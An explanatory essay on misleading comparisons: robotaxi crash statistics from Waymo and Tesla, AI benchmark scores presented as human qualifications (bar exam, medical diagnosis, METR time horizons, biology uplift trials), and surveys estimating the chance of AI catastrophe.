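The last step is to count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two human drivers each go 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, although each driver crashed after 100. A robotaxi that also crashes after 100 miles has done as well as they did, but it would look twice as bad compared with a rate of one crash per 200 miles. In 2022, US drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, involving 3.3 vehicles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a "human-driver baseline" of about 2.1 crashes per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi company's crash reports with that figure would make the company look much worse than it is.

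Waymo's method is far more careful than Tesla's, but it doesn't fully justify what Peña told the Senate. Waymo says on its website that the comparison accounts for "many but not all" of the factors that affect crash risk. For example, crashes are more common late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for time of day because the mileage data are annual averages. This might make its cars look safer or less safe than they are, depending on when they drive. Peña should have said "in the same areas" instead of "in the same conditions". Quartz (2026) went further than Peña, reporting that the human drivers had traveled "identical routes".

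### Three serious crashes

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo estimates that they had 841 fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 82 percent. This works out to about 183 crashes for Waymo and 1,024 for human drivers, or 5.6 times as many. The reduction is between about 79 and 85 percent after allowing for chance in Waymo's count. These figures support Peña's "5x fewer injury-causing crashes" well as an average, but the multiple ranges from about 3 in Los Angeles to 10 in San Francisco. It also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with 404 for human drivers, and 88 front-to-rear crashes, compared with 169.

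The claim about serious injuries is based on far fewer crashes. The table shows reconstructed counts for four versions of the claim. The first version uses the mileage that Grzelewski reported in February and the human crash rate on Waymo's website that month, and the others use the reductions that Waymo published later.

| Miles driven | Serious crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's serious crashes | Multiple (95% interval) |
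|---|---|---|---|
| 127 million | 29 | 3 | 10 (3 to 47) |
| 171 million | 38 | 3 | 13 (4 to 61) |
| 220 million | 50 | 3 | 17 (6 to 81) |
| 271 million | 58 | 3 | 19 (7 to 94) |

The multiple nearly doubled because the expected number of serious crashes kept growing while Waymo's count stayed at about three. At its earlier rate, Waymo would have had three or four more in the later miles. Its software may have improved, or it may have been lucky. Late police reports may also have kept the count low, because Waymo uses them to classify injuries as serious and marks a crash "unknown" if it can't get the report before publication. One more serious crash would reduce the latest multiple from 19 to about 14. "Tenfold" was a fair estimate when Peña used it, but the data were also consistent with threefold.

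The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. For *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS researchers reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 percent lower than that of human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. For injury crashes, the reduction was 81 percent, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. IIHS classified the crashes itself but relied on Waymo for the crash reports and mileage.

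The IIHS results also depend heavily on which crashes are counted. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes an earlier study of Waymo's first 7.1 million miles, which likewise found 80 percent fewer injury crashes but only 55 percent fewer police-reported ones. A company could call the same cars five times safer or about twice as safe, depending on which of these crashes it counted.

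In January 2026, David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative wrote that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. That claim is now hard to defend for Waymo's injury crashes on city streets, but it remains true of Waymo's competitors, which don't publish their driverless mileage.

Waymo's cars often travel empty, so there are fewer people aboard to injure. This weakens its safety figures less than it might seem to, because airbag crashes have also fallen by 82 percent, and an airbag can go off in an empty car. The figures are more limited in other ways. They leave out freeways, Waymo has little experience of snow, and the average human driver used for comparison includes drunk and distracted ones. That average is the right comparison for a city deciding whether robotaxis would make its present traffic safer.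 A sober, careful driver deciding whether to take a robotaxi home needs the crash rate of similar drivers, which is lower, but Waymo says it can't calculate that rate because nobody knows how many miles such people drive.

### Counting deaths

Neither company's claim shows that its cars kill fewer people. About 39,345 people died on US roads in 2024, and Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, which works out to about 1.23 deaths per 100 million miles, or one every 81 million miles. A company's cars must therefore drive a very long way before their death rate can be meaningfully compared with the national one.

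By the rule of three, a company whose cars had killed nobody would need about 244 million miles of driving to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate was below the national rate. If its cars had killed people, it would need many more miles. The table gives approximate mileages at which the confidence interval for the company's rate would fall entirely below the human rate.

| What the company wants to show | Deaths expected of human drivers | Deaths in its own record | Miles needed |
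|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer deaths, with none so far | 3 | 0 | 244 million |
| Half as many deaths | 16 | 8 | 1.3 billion |
| 20 percent fewer deaths | 100 | 80 | 8.1 billion |

The research organization RAND did the first of these calculations in 2016, using the death rate at the time, and got 275 million miles. It estimated that 100 test cars driving day and night would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week and would need 16 months. At that pace, it would take nearly 40 years to demonstrate a 20 percent reduction in the death rate.

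These mileages are probably too low for Waymo, because the national rate includes rural roads, where Koopman notes that death rates are nearly twice as high. Waymo accepts that it hasn't driven far enough to report deaths separately, and includes them with serious injuries. In June, however, Waymo (2026) described its first 220 million miles as "the equivalent of over 250 human lifetimes behind the wheel". At the national rate, human drivers would cause fewer than three deaths over that distance, so the comparison with lifetimes makes the evidence about deaths sound stronger than it is.

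Tesla is better placed to make a claim about deaths because its customers have driven more than 6.5 billion miles with FSD. At the national rate, about 80 deaths would be expected over that distance. Koopman points out that Tesla publishes no death count and argues that the company's automatic crash records don't show who was injured. Tesla still says that FSD could save more than 32,000 lives a year. According to Reuters, that estimate assumes that FSD-equipped Teslas replace every vehicle in the country, including trucks and motorcycles, and are at least seven times safer than each vehicle they replace.

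### The child in Santa Monica

After one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, Waymo argued that the car had braked sooner than a person would have, and that a modeled attentive driver would have hit the child at a higher speed. Waymo calls this modeled driver NIEON, for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict".

NIEON is a stricter standard than the average driver in one respect, because it is never drunk or looking at a phone. The claim is also plausible, since at short range a small delay in braking makes a big difference to the speed of impact. Suppose a car traveling at 17 mph, as Waymo's was, brakes hard (at 7 meters per second squared) and hits someone at 6 mph. If it had started braking a quarter of a second later, it would have hit them at 13 mph.

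But this calculation assumes that the human driver would also have been going 17 mph. A person who saw children outside a school might have slowed down before anyone stepped into the road. In the same example, a driver going 12 mph could have braked a quarter of a second later than the robotaxi and still stopped before reaching the child. Another driver might have been going 25 mph. A model of how quickly an attentive person reacts can't predict how fast that person would have chosen to drive, and the choice of speed may have mattered most.

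Waymo also made the comparison after the crash, using its own model. To learn whether its cars generally do better than attentive drivers near schools, a regulator would need the results for every similar encounter, including those in which the modeled driver stopped in time and the robotaxi didn't. Waymo's claim is some evidence about braking in one crash, but it doesn't support the broader claim that its cars are safer than an attentive human driver.

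### Ninety percent fewer and ten times safer

"90 percent fewer crashes" and "10 times fewer crashes" describe the same result. If human drivers have *m* times as many crashes as the machine, the reduction is 1 − 1/*m*. A multiple of 2 is a 50 percent reduction, 5 is 80 percent, 10 is 90 percent and 20 is 95 percent.

Multiples and percentages may still leave different impressions. Going from 10 to 20 times safer prevents only five more of every 100 crashes that human drivers would have had, though it sounds like a huge advance. Percentages can hide differences. Tesla's 85 percent, which Elon Musk showed to shareholders, leaves 15 crashes in every 100. The reduction in major collisions on main through roads, compared with modern Teslas driven by hand, is 69 percent, which doesn't sound very different but leaves 31. Waymo used multiples before the Senate and uses percentages on its website,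 and the press repeats the percentages in headlines such as Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). Giving both crash counts would avoid the problem.

"Safer" is less precise than either number. A car could have fewer injury crashes and still block fire engines or pass stopped school buses. Reuters quotes John Scanlon, a Waymo safety researcher, as saying that the field needs "very specific research questions and very specific conclusions". Waymo's testimony should be just as specific.

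### Rewriting both claims

Tesla could have told the Senate this, using figures from its European page:

> From January to October 2025, North American drivers using FSD (Supervised) had 382 collisions that set off an airbag or similar restraint, in 1.9 billion miles. At the crash rates of people driving modern Teslas by hand, we would expect about 750 on the same mix of roads. Drivers chose when to use FSD, and we haven't adjusted for weather, traffic or time of day, so we can't be sure that the software caused the difference. Drivers also supervised FSD and could take over, so these results don't measure how safe it would be without a driver.

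Waymo could now write:

> By June 2026, our cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver and had been in about 183 crashes that injured someone. We estimate that average human drivers would have been in about 1,024 over the same distance on city streets in the same areas. We had about 3 crashes causing serious injury or death, compared with an estimated 58 for human drivers, but 3 is too few to tell reliably how many times lower our rate is. We left out freeways and couldn't adjust for time of day. We haven't driven far enough to know whether our cars cause fewer deaths.

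## Comparing benchmark scores with human qualifications

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, likened using it to talking to a PhD-level expert in any subject. An employer can learn much more from a doctorate than from a test score. Someone with a PhD in chemistry can answer hard questions about chemistry, but has also spent years choosing a problem, repeating failed experiments and defending the results to other chemists. In people these abilities usually occur together, so a doctorate is a reasonable guide to all of them.

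AI models often lack skills that a person with the same test scores would usually have. A model may answer written chemistry questions better than most chemists and still be bad at planning a month of experiments or noticing that a result looks wrong. A label such as "PhD-level" or "like a research intern" usually rests on a score for a selected set of tasks, but the audience takes it to mean that the model has the full range of abilities such a person would have.

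OpenAI was more cautious in a collection of case studies about GPT-5's use in science. It called the cases "curated illustrations" rather than a systematic sample. It also warned that GPT-5 could invent plausible citations and proofs, and could pursue unproductive lines of reasoning unless someone corrected it, so "expert oversight remains essential". A buyer who had heard only Altman's comparison might reasonably have thought that GPT-5 was itself an expert.

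### GPT-4 and the bar exam

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) gave GPT-4's score on the Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing test for lawyers in most US states, as 298 out of 400, or around the 90th percentile. A percentile only ranks a score within a particular group, and OpenAI's estimate relied on people who sat the exam in February, many of whom had failed it the previous July. The result therefore didn't show that GPT-4 was better than nine lawyers in ten, as many people took it to mean.

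Eric Martínez re-analyzed the result later that year using other comparison groups. The table shows his estimates as *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) summarizes them.

| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's original estimate | About 90th |
| People who took the exam in July | 68th |
| Qualified attorneys | 45th |
| Qualified attorneys, written sections only | 15th |

Every row uses the same GPT-4 answers. Among people qualified to practice law, GPT-4 ranked slightly below the middle overall and near the bottom on the written sections, which are more like legal work than multiple-choice questions are.

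Percentiles also distort the distance between two scores. GPT-3.5, the previous model, scored 213, around the 10th percentile. The 85 points between it and GPT-4 spanned 80 percentiles because so many human scores fall in that range. Percentiles can also understate a model's performance. GPT-4 got the highest possible mark on a high-school biology exam, but OpenAI's chart put it at the 85th percentile because 15 percent of students get that mark too.

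Even a correct percentile wouldn't show how well GPT-4 could practice law. State bar examiners use the exam to license people who have usually studied law for years and can already talk to a client. *Caveat Lector* (2024) adds that GPT-4 had passed only once, nobody had replicated the result, and OpenAI had disclosed nothing about how it built the training data. OpenAI checked that data for test questions, but outsiders couldn't repeat the checks. *Caveat Lector* still calls the performance "unquestionably impressive", because parts of the exam require candidates to draft memos about complex cases.

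### Doctors without colleagues or search engines

Microsoft made a bolder comparison. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes MAI-DxO, a system in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. On a set of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system correctly diagnosed 80 percent and practicing physicians correctly diagnosed 20 percent. The researchers wrote that the system was "surpassing experienced physicians by 4x on accuracy".

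The test was more realistic than most. Doctors and AI systems both began with a two- or three-sentence summary of the patient, then asked questions and ordered tests until they were ready to commit to a diagnosis. A second language model with access to the full case file supplied the findings. The researchers also kept the 56 most recent cases hidden until they had finished designing the system. Most of these had appeared after the models' training data ended, so memorization is unlikely to explain the system's success.

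The human side of the comparison is weaker. The 21 doctors had a median of 12 years' experience, but 17 were primary care physicians and the other four were hospital generalists. In practice, they would have sent many of these patients to a specialist. The researchers told them not to use search engines, AI models or any other online source of medical information. The researchers set no time limit but asked them to complete as many cases as possible, and the doctors spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each.

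Banning searches was reasonable, because the doctors could have found the published cases online. With the ban, the experiment is a fair test of what a generalist can diagnose alone and from memory. But it doesn't measure how well doctors diagnose patients, which is what most people would understand by "four times as accurate as physicians". The researchers acknowledge all of this, and ask whether AI systems should be compared with individual physicians or hospital teams. A team is the better comparison for a system that combines a generalist's range with a specialist's depth. A team with access to reference books would probably have scored well above 20 percent, but nobody knows whether it would have reached 80.

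The choice of cases matters just as much, because the journal selects them for difficulty and teaching value, and none of the patients was healthy or had a harmless condition. Nori and colleagues therefore couldn't measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in someone who had none. A family doctor spends much of the day seeing people who will get better without treatment, and a system that diagnosed a rare disease in each of them would do a lot of harm.

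One mismatch favored the doctors. The researchers calculated the AI systems' headline scores from all 304 cases but the doctors' scores from only the latest 56, on which AI systems tended to do better. The best doctor scored 41 percent, so MAI-DxO was far ahead of every generalist in the study. Microsoft could have accurately described this strong result as "four times as many correct diagnoses as generalists working alone, without reference materials, on unusually difficult cases".

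### What developers leave out about the humans

A developer who says that a model is "above human level" needs a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. Many benchmarks don't have one. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks for models that interpret images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. The time limit matters because a model that beats people who had ten seconds per picture may not beat people who had a minute.

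For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks. About a third included a comparison with a human baseline. Only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so a model's narrow lead over humans or another model could often have been due to chance. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a 2025 reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, calls for developers to state how many people took part in the human baseline, how they were recruited, what qualifications they had and what resources they could use.

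Bean and colleagues were mainly concerned with construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability it is supposed to measure. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks they reviewed used complete real-world tasks, and nearly half came with no evidence of their validity. One of the review's examples is a benchmark that borrows questions from AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators, so the questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A high score therefore wouldn't show that a model could handle larger numbers, which was difficult for language models at the time. The choice of numbers hardly matters for a human contestant, because anyone good enough to solve the problems can also multiply large numbers, given time.

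The same reasoning applies to most exams designed for people. Examiners don't test what they can take for granted in a human candidate, and a model may lack it.

### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Most people who use such labels don't define them, but OpenAI defined this one as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

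The definition covers less than the title suggests. A human intern can usually take a vague instruction, ask a sensible question about it, and need less help as the summer goes on. OpenAI didn't claim any of these abilities, and reported that over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. People still set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

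OpenAI published more detail in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) that OpenAI estimated how often its agents finished a task without human help.

| Type of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
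| Monitoring training runs | Not given | 79% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | Not given | 25% |

These figures don't contradict the September claim, because an intern can work under direction and the table counts only unaided work. But few people would guess from the word "intern" that the success rate for one kind of work was more than three times the rate for another. A manager needs to know which jobs to hand over, and an average of 79 and 25 percent would misstate both rates. The press can make a similar mistake by quoting only one rate. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) at least adds in its headline that the agents stumble on core software engineering.

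The rates also depend on which tasks OpenAI's researchers gave the agents. As agents improve, people tend to trust them with harder work, which lowers the success rate and hides some of the improvement. OpenAI's September analysis also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If agents attempted 150 tasks, succeeded at 50, failed at 50 and had uncertain outcomes on the other 50, this method would give a success rate of 50 percent, while the true rate could be anything from 33 to 67 percent.

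### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, based the best-known chart of AI progress on the familiar comparison of tasks by how long they would take a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure, called the 50 percent time horizon. A model with a time horizon of four hours can complete half of the tasks that take people four hours.

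METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates time horizons. METR uses tasks that a computer can grade automatically, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks as quickly as they can, then averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean to give less weight to very slow attempts. It uses estimated times for the remaining tasks. An AI agent then attempts each task six times.

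METR next fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. If a task takes humans a time *t*, the curve can be written as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *β* controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 1/2 for any *β*. METR fits *h* and *β* to the agent's results, as it describes in an analysis of its modeling assumptions (METR, 2026).

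For an agent with a horizon of eight hours and a *β* of 1, the formula predicts success on 80 percent of two-hour tasks, 50 percent of eight-hour tasks and 20 percent of 32-hour tasks. The agent would reach 99 percent only on tasks of about five minutes, if the curve still held for tasks that short. This example shows how much the choice of 50 percent affects the headline figure. METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons because it would need many more tasks to measure them.

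### "A week's worth of human work"

In November 2026, METR updated its chart with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had reached task lengths of about a work week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. The article's headline and opening omit that the measure is based on a 50% success rate.

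METR has repeatedly rejected the idea that a model with a one-week time horizon can do anything a person can do in a week, though many readers will conclude this. In January, one of the original paper's main authors explained that a horizon of a given length doesn't mean people can delegate all shorter tasks to AI, because some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98 percent of the time (METR, 2026). Running the agent again may not help. GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people roughly 90 minutes to three hours, and failed every time on another third.

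A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work by itself. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the comparison with human time understates their speed. A model with a week-long horizon might finish a task that takes a person a week in a day.

The horizon depends heavily on the kind of work. METR's researchers found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks. At that ratio, a model with an eight-hour horizon for programming would have a horizon of only 5 to 12 minutes for on-screen tasks. A METR researcher put the horizon of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a 2025 model, at about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

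METR's human testers had about five years of relevant experience but were new to each task. Someone who already knew the project would often be faster, so a task that METR estimates at a week may take much less time for the employee who normally does it. However, METR ignores failed attempts by humans, and counting them would increase its time estimates.

The estimates are also imprecise. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The test had too few long tasks for a more precise estimate. Even after METR enlarged it in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks would take people eight hours or more, and in May METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. The longer tasks in the November update should help, but METR relies more on estimated human times for long tasks because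 paying people to spend weeks on a test is expensive.

Doubling the time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analyzed METR's 228 tasks with a more flexible curve and found that two-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

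The largest gap is between tasks that a computer can grade and tasks that require judgment. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included both. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the new tests of AI systems that the models designed useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Earlier that month, METR had similarly judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

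An employer might prefer to test models directly on the job's tasks. The research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch is one small organization with its own standards, but it did test whether models could do employees' work, which is what "like an employee" implies.

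### Virology questions and laboratory work

Comparisons with human qualifications are especially common in warnings about biological weapons. When a model outscores expert virologists on written questions, readers can easily infer that anyone with access to it has an expert virologist's help. Two studies from February 2026 tested parts of that inference and got very different results.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology problems they solved on a computer, including the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of expert-written questions. Novices with AI models were "4.16× more accurate" than novices with only the internet, and often matched or beat human experts. That figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, or roughly three and a half times, so the assisted novices still got most answers wrong. On one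 benchmark, which required long answers about virology, AI made no clear difference.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks resembling the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Four people in the AI group completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group.

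The trial was too small to show that AI models don't help novices make viruses, though a company could cite this result as proof that its models don't. The researchers expected 19 percent of the internet group to finish, and only 7 percent did. With so few successes, the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of AI runs from about a quarter of the internet group's completion rate to 2.6 times that rate. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial this size would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect.

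The study also found signs of a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69 percent successfully grew cells, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through each task. When the researchers pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

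The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Written questions test whether a model, or a person using it, can produce the right answer. Laboratory work also requires steady hands, clean technique and the ability to recognize unhealthy cells. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or how to recognize a bad answer. In the trial, the models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and novices had trouble spotting the mistakes.

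Neither study shows how much current models would help. Most of the trial took place before GPT-5 came out, and its participants had only four hours of training in using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. A malicious group might also include someone with laboratory experience, who could make better use of a model's answers. But the trial supplied a fully equipped laboratory and simplified some steps, so a real novice would face obstacles that the participants didn't. Higher benchmark scores since 2025 are a reason to repeat the trial with current models, but they are no substitute for the results of a new trial.

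### What the labels get right

Developers can reply that these labels convey an important truth, that AI has improved very quickly. In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), OpenAI complained that most of the world still thought of AI as "chatbots and better search". Someone with that picture would have been badly unprepared for what the models could already do, and a list of benchmark scores wouldn't have helped much. They would at least learn from "research intern" that the software carries out tasks as well as answering questions.

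People who follow AI closely have also underestimated its progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, after Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) called the forecast much too conservative. The interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra didn't take the exact number literally. If the reports of a work-week horizon in November are right, the horizon reached about 40 hours, which Cotra had given roughly a one-in-five chance of exceeding. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the comparison is approximate.

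Other measures also show AI progress speeding up. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index grew almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI cautioned that the acceleration it had found was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and might not extend to other work.

Skeptics choose their tasks as selectively as developers do. "It can't even make a cup of coffee" was a fair description of a model in 2025, but a software company could not have used it to judge whether the model could replace some of its programmers' work. A critic who mentions only the 25 percent success rate for serving code, and not that success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, would leave an official as poorly informed as the word "intern" would.

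Human comparisons can be useful for describing progress. If models do the same tasks and are graded in the same way, the results show how much better this year's model is than last year's, even if nobody agrees on what a PhD involves. That doesn't justify using a job title to describe what a model can safely do alone, which depends on the tasks it does worst as well as those it does best.

### Rewriting the claims

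A developer describing the biological risk from its models could write:

In the summer of 2025, researchers gave 77 novices access to AI models and the internet, and 76 others access to the internet only. After eight weeks in a laboratory, four people with AI and five without it had completed the core steps used to make a harmless virus. The trial was too small to rule out that AI more than doubled the chance of success, and it didn't test the models we sell today.

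OpenAI could replace "automated research intern" with its own later figures:

> We estimate that in October 2026 our agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. In March, the figures were 23 and 13 percent. Success ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves our models. Our researchers chose which tasks to give the agents, and people still decide what to study and which results to trust.

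To justify the word "intern", OpenAI could give human interns the same tasks and tools, with a stated time limit, and publish both sets of results.

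## Comparing the chance of an AI catastrophe with familiar dangers

In *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, a New York Times essay, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) asked readers to imagine boarding a plane after half the engineers who built it had warned of a 10 percent chance that it would crash and kill everyone on board. They then reported that, in a 2022 survey of over 700 leading academics and researchers, half gave AI at least a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction or something similar. They concluded that technology companies were racing to put all of humanity on that plane.

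The comparison spread quickly. According to the highlights in *Video Link*, when Raskin repeated it to the television journalist Lester Holt, Holt replied, "Leave me at the gate!" By May, Manila Bulletin's *The dark side of AI* (2023) described the people surveyed as researchers that Harris and Raskin "spoke to".

### The survey behind the plane

The research project AI Impacts ran the survey. According to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), it contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 (17 percent) replied. Publishing at these conferences doesn't mean that someone helped build ChatGPT, so calling the respondents "the engineers who built it" is an exaggeration.

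To keep the survey short, AI Impacts showed many of its questions to only a random fraction of respondents. One question asked how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median of its 149 answers was 5 percent. Another asked how likely it was that human inability to control AI would cause the same outcome. The median of its 162 answers was 10 percent. The essay's "half" fits the second question, so it represents about 80 people, although readers would assume more than 350.

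The 162 respondents were chosen at random, so they should resemble the others, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the share answering 10 percent or more runs from about 42 to 58 percent. The 83 percent who never replied are a bigger concern, since people who fear AI may be more willing to answer. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, makes a good case that this effect is small. The invitations didn't mention risk, and in the next survey, people who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median answer as everyone else.

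*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers in late 2023. Depending on the question, between 37.8 and 51.4 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The median was 10 percent when the question specified losing control of AI, and 5 percent when it asked about AI in general. This makes no logical sense, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. When an earlier survey showed the same pattern, AI Impacts suggested in 2022 that it might be noise, or that a specific story feels more probable than a general one. Its recurrence in a much larger survey makes noise less likely.

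Estimates depend even more on who answers than on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard gave a median answer between 40 and 60 percent to a slightly altered version of the general question. Researchers put the general question to 241 AI models for *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

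| Who answered | Cause named in the question | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 149 AI researchers, 2022 | Future AI advances | 5% |
| 162 AI researchers, 2022 | Human inability to control AI | 10% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Future AI advances | 5% |
| Audience at a Harvard event | Future AI advances, if "unimpeded" | 40 to 60% |
| 241 language models, 2026 | Future AI advances | 10% |

The Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk. The models' answers varied far less than human experts' answers do, but the models were probably trained on much the same text, including news about these surveys, so they are far from being 241 independent sources.

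AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the findings of the newest survey in the series, from 2024. AI Impacts calls it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although its own 2023 survey had 1,198 more respondents. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on a more recent survey, in which more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Someone could hold that policy view at almost any estimate of the risk.

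Reassuring headlines also overstate survey results. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) relied on a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers. Writing for the team in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam said the results suggested that they were not. But a researcher can consider disinformation more pressing than extinction and still put the chance of extinction at 5 percent. Grace, who has a rival survey, also notes that only 4 percent of the people contacted for the London survey responded.

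Readers can also easily confuse the share of researchers who hold a view with the size of the risk. As AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* points out, a median estimate of 5 percent doesn't mean that 5 percent of researchers expect disaster. Similarly, the headline of Bove (2023), *A.I. could lead to a 'nuclear-level catastrophe'*, attributed that view to a third of researchers, which doesn't mean that the chance of catastrophe is one-third.

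### Counted flights and personal judgments

The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa called the plane comparison "wildly misleading", because flight safety rests on well-understood physics and data, while the AI estimates were "just made-up numbers". The first half of this objection is right. Airlines know their crash rate because they count crashes and flights. The industry's 2022 figure was 0.11 per million flights, or about 1 in 9 million. MIT Jameel Clinic's *Stratospheric safety standards* puts this in familiar terms: someone who flew daily would need 25,214 years to reach a "100 percent chance" of a fatal accident. (The chance would actually be about 63 percent, since small risks don't simply add up.)

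AI has never caused human extinction, so the survey respondents had no past cases to count and had to rely on personal judgment. Grace and colleagues warn that the respondents are experts in AI and may lack skill in forecasting. The respondents' answers also depended on how a question was asked. Some were asked for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task, and they gave an answer 17 years away. Others were asked how likely this was by certain fixed years, and their answers implied a 50% chance in 34 years.

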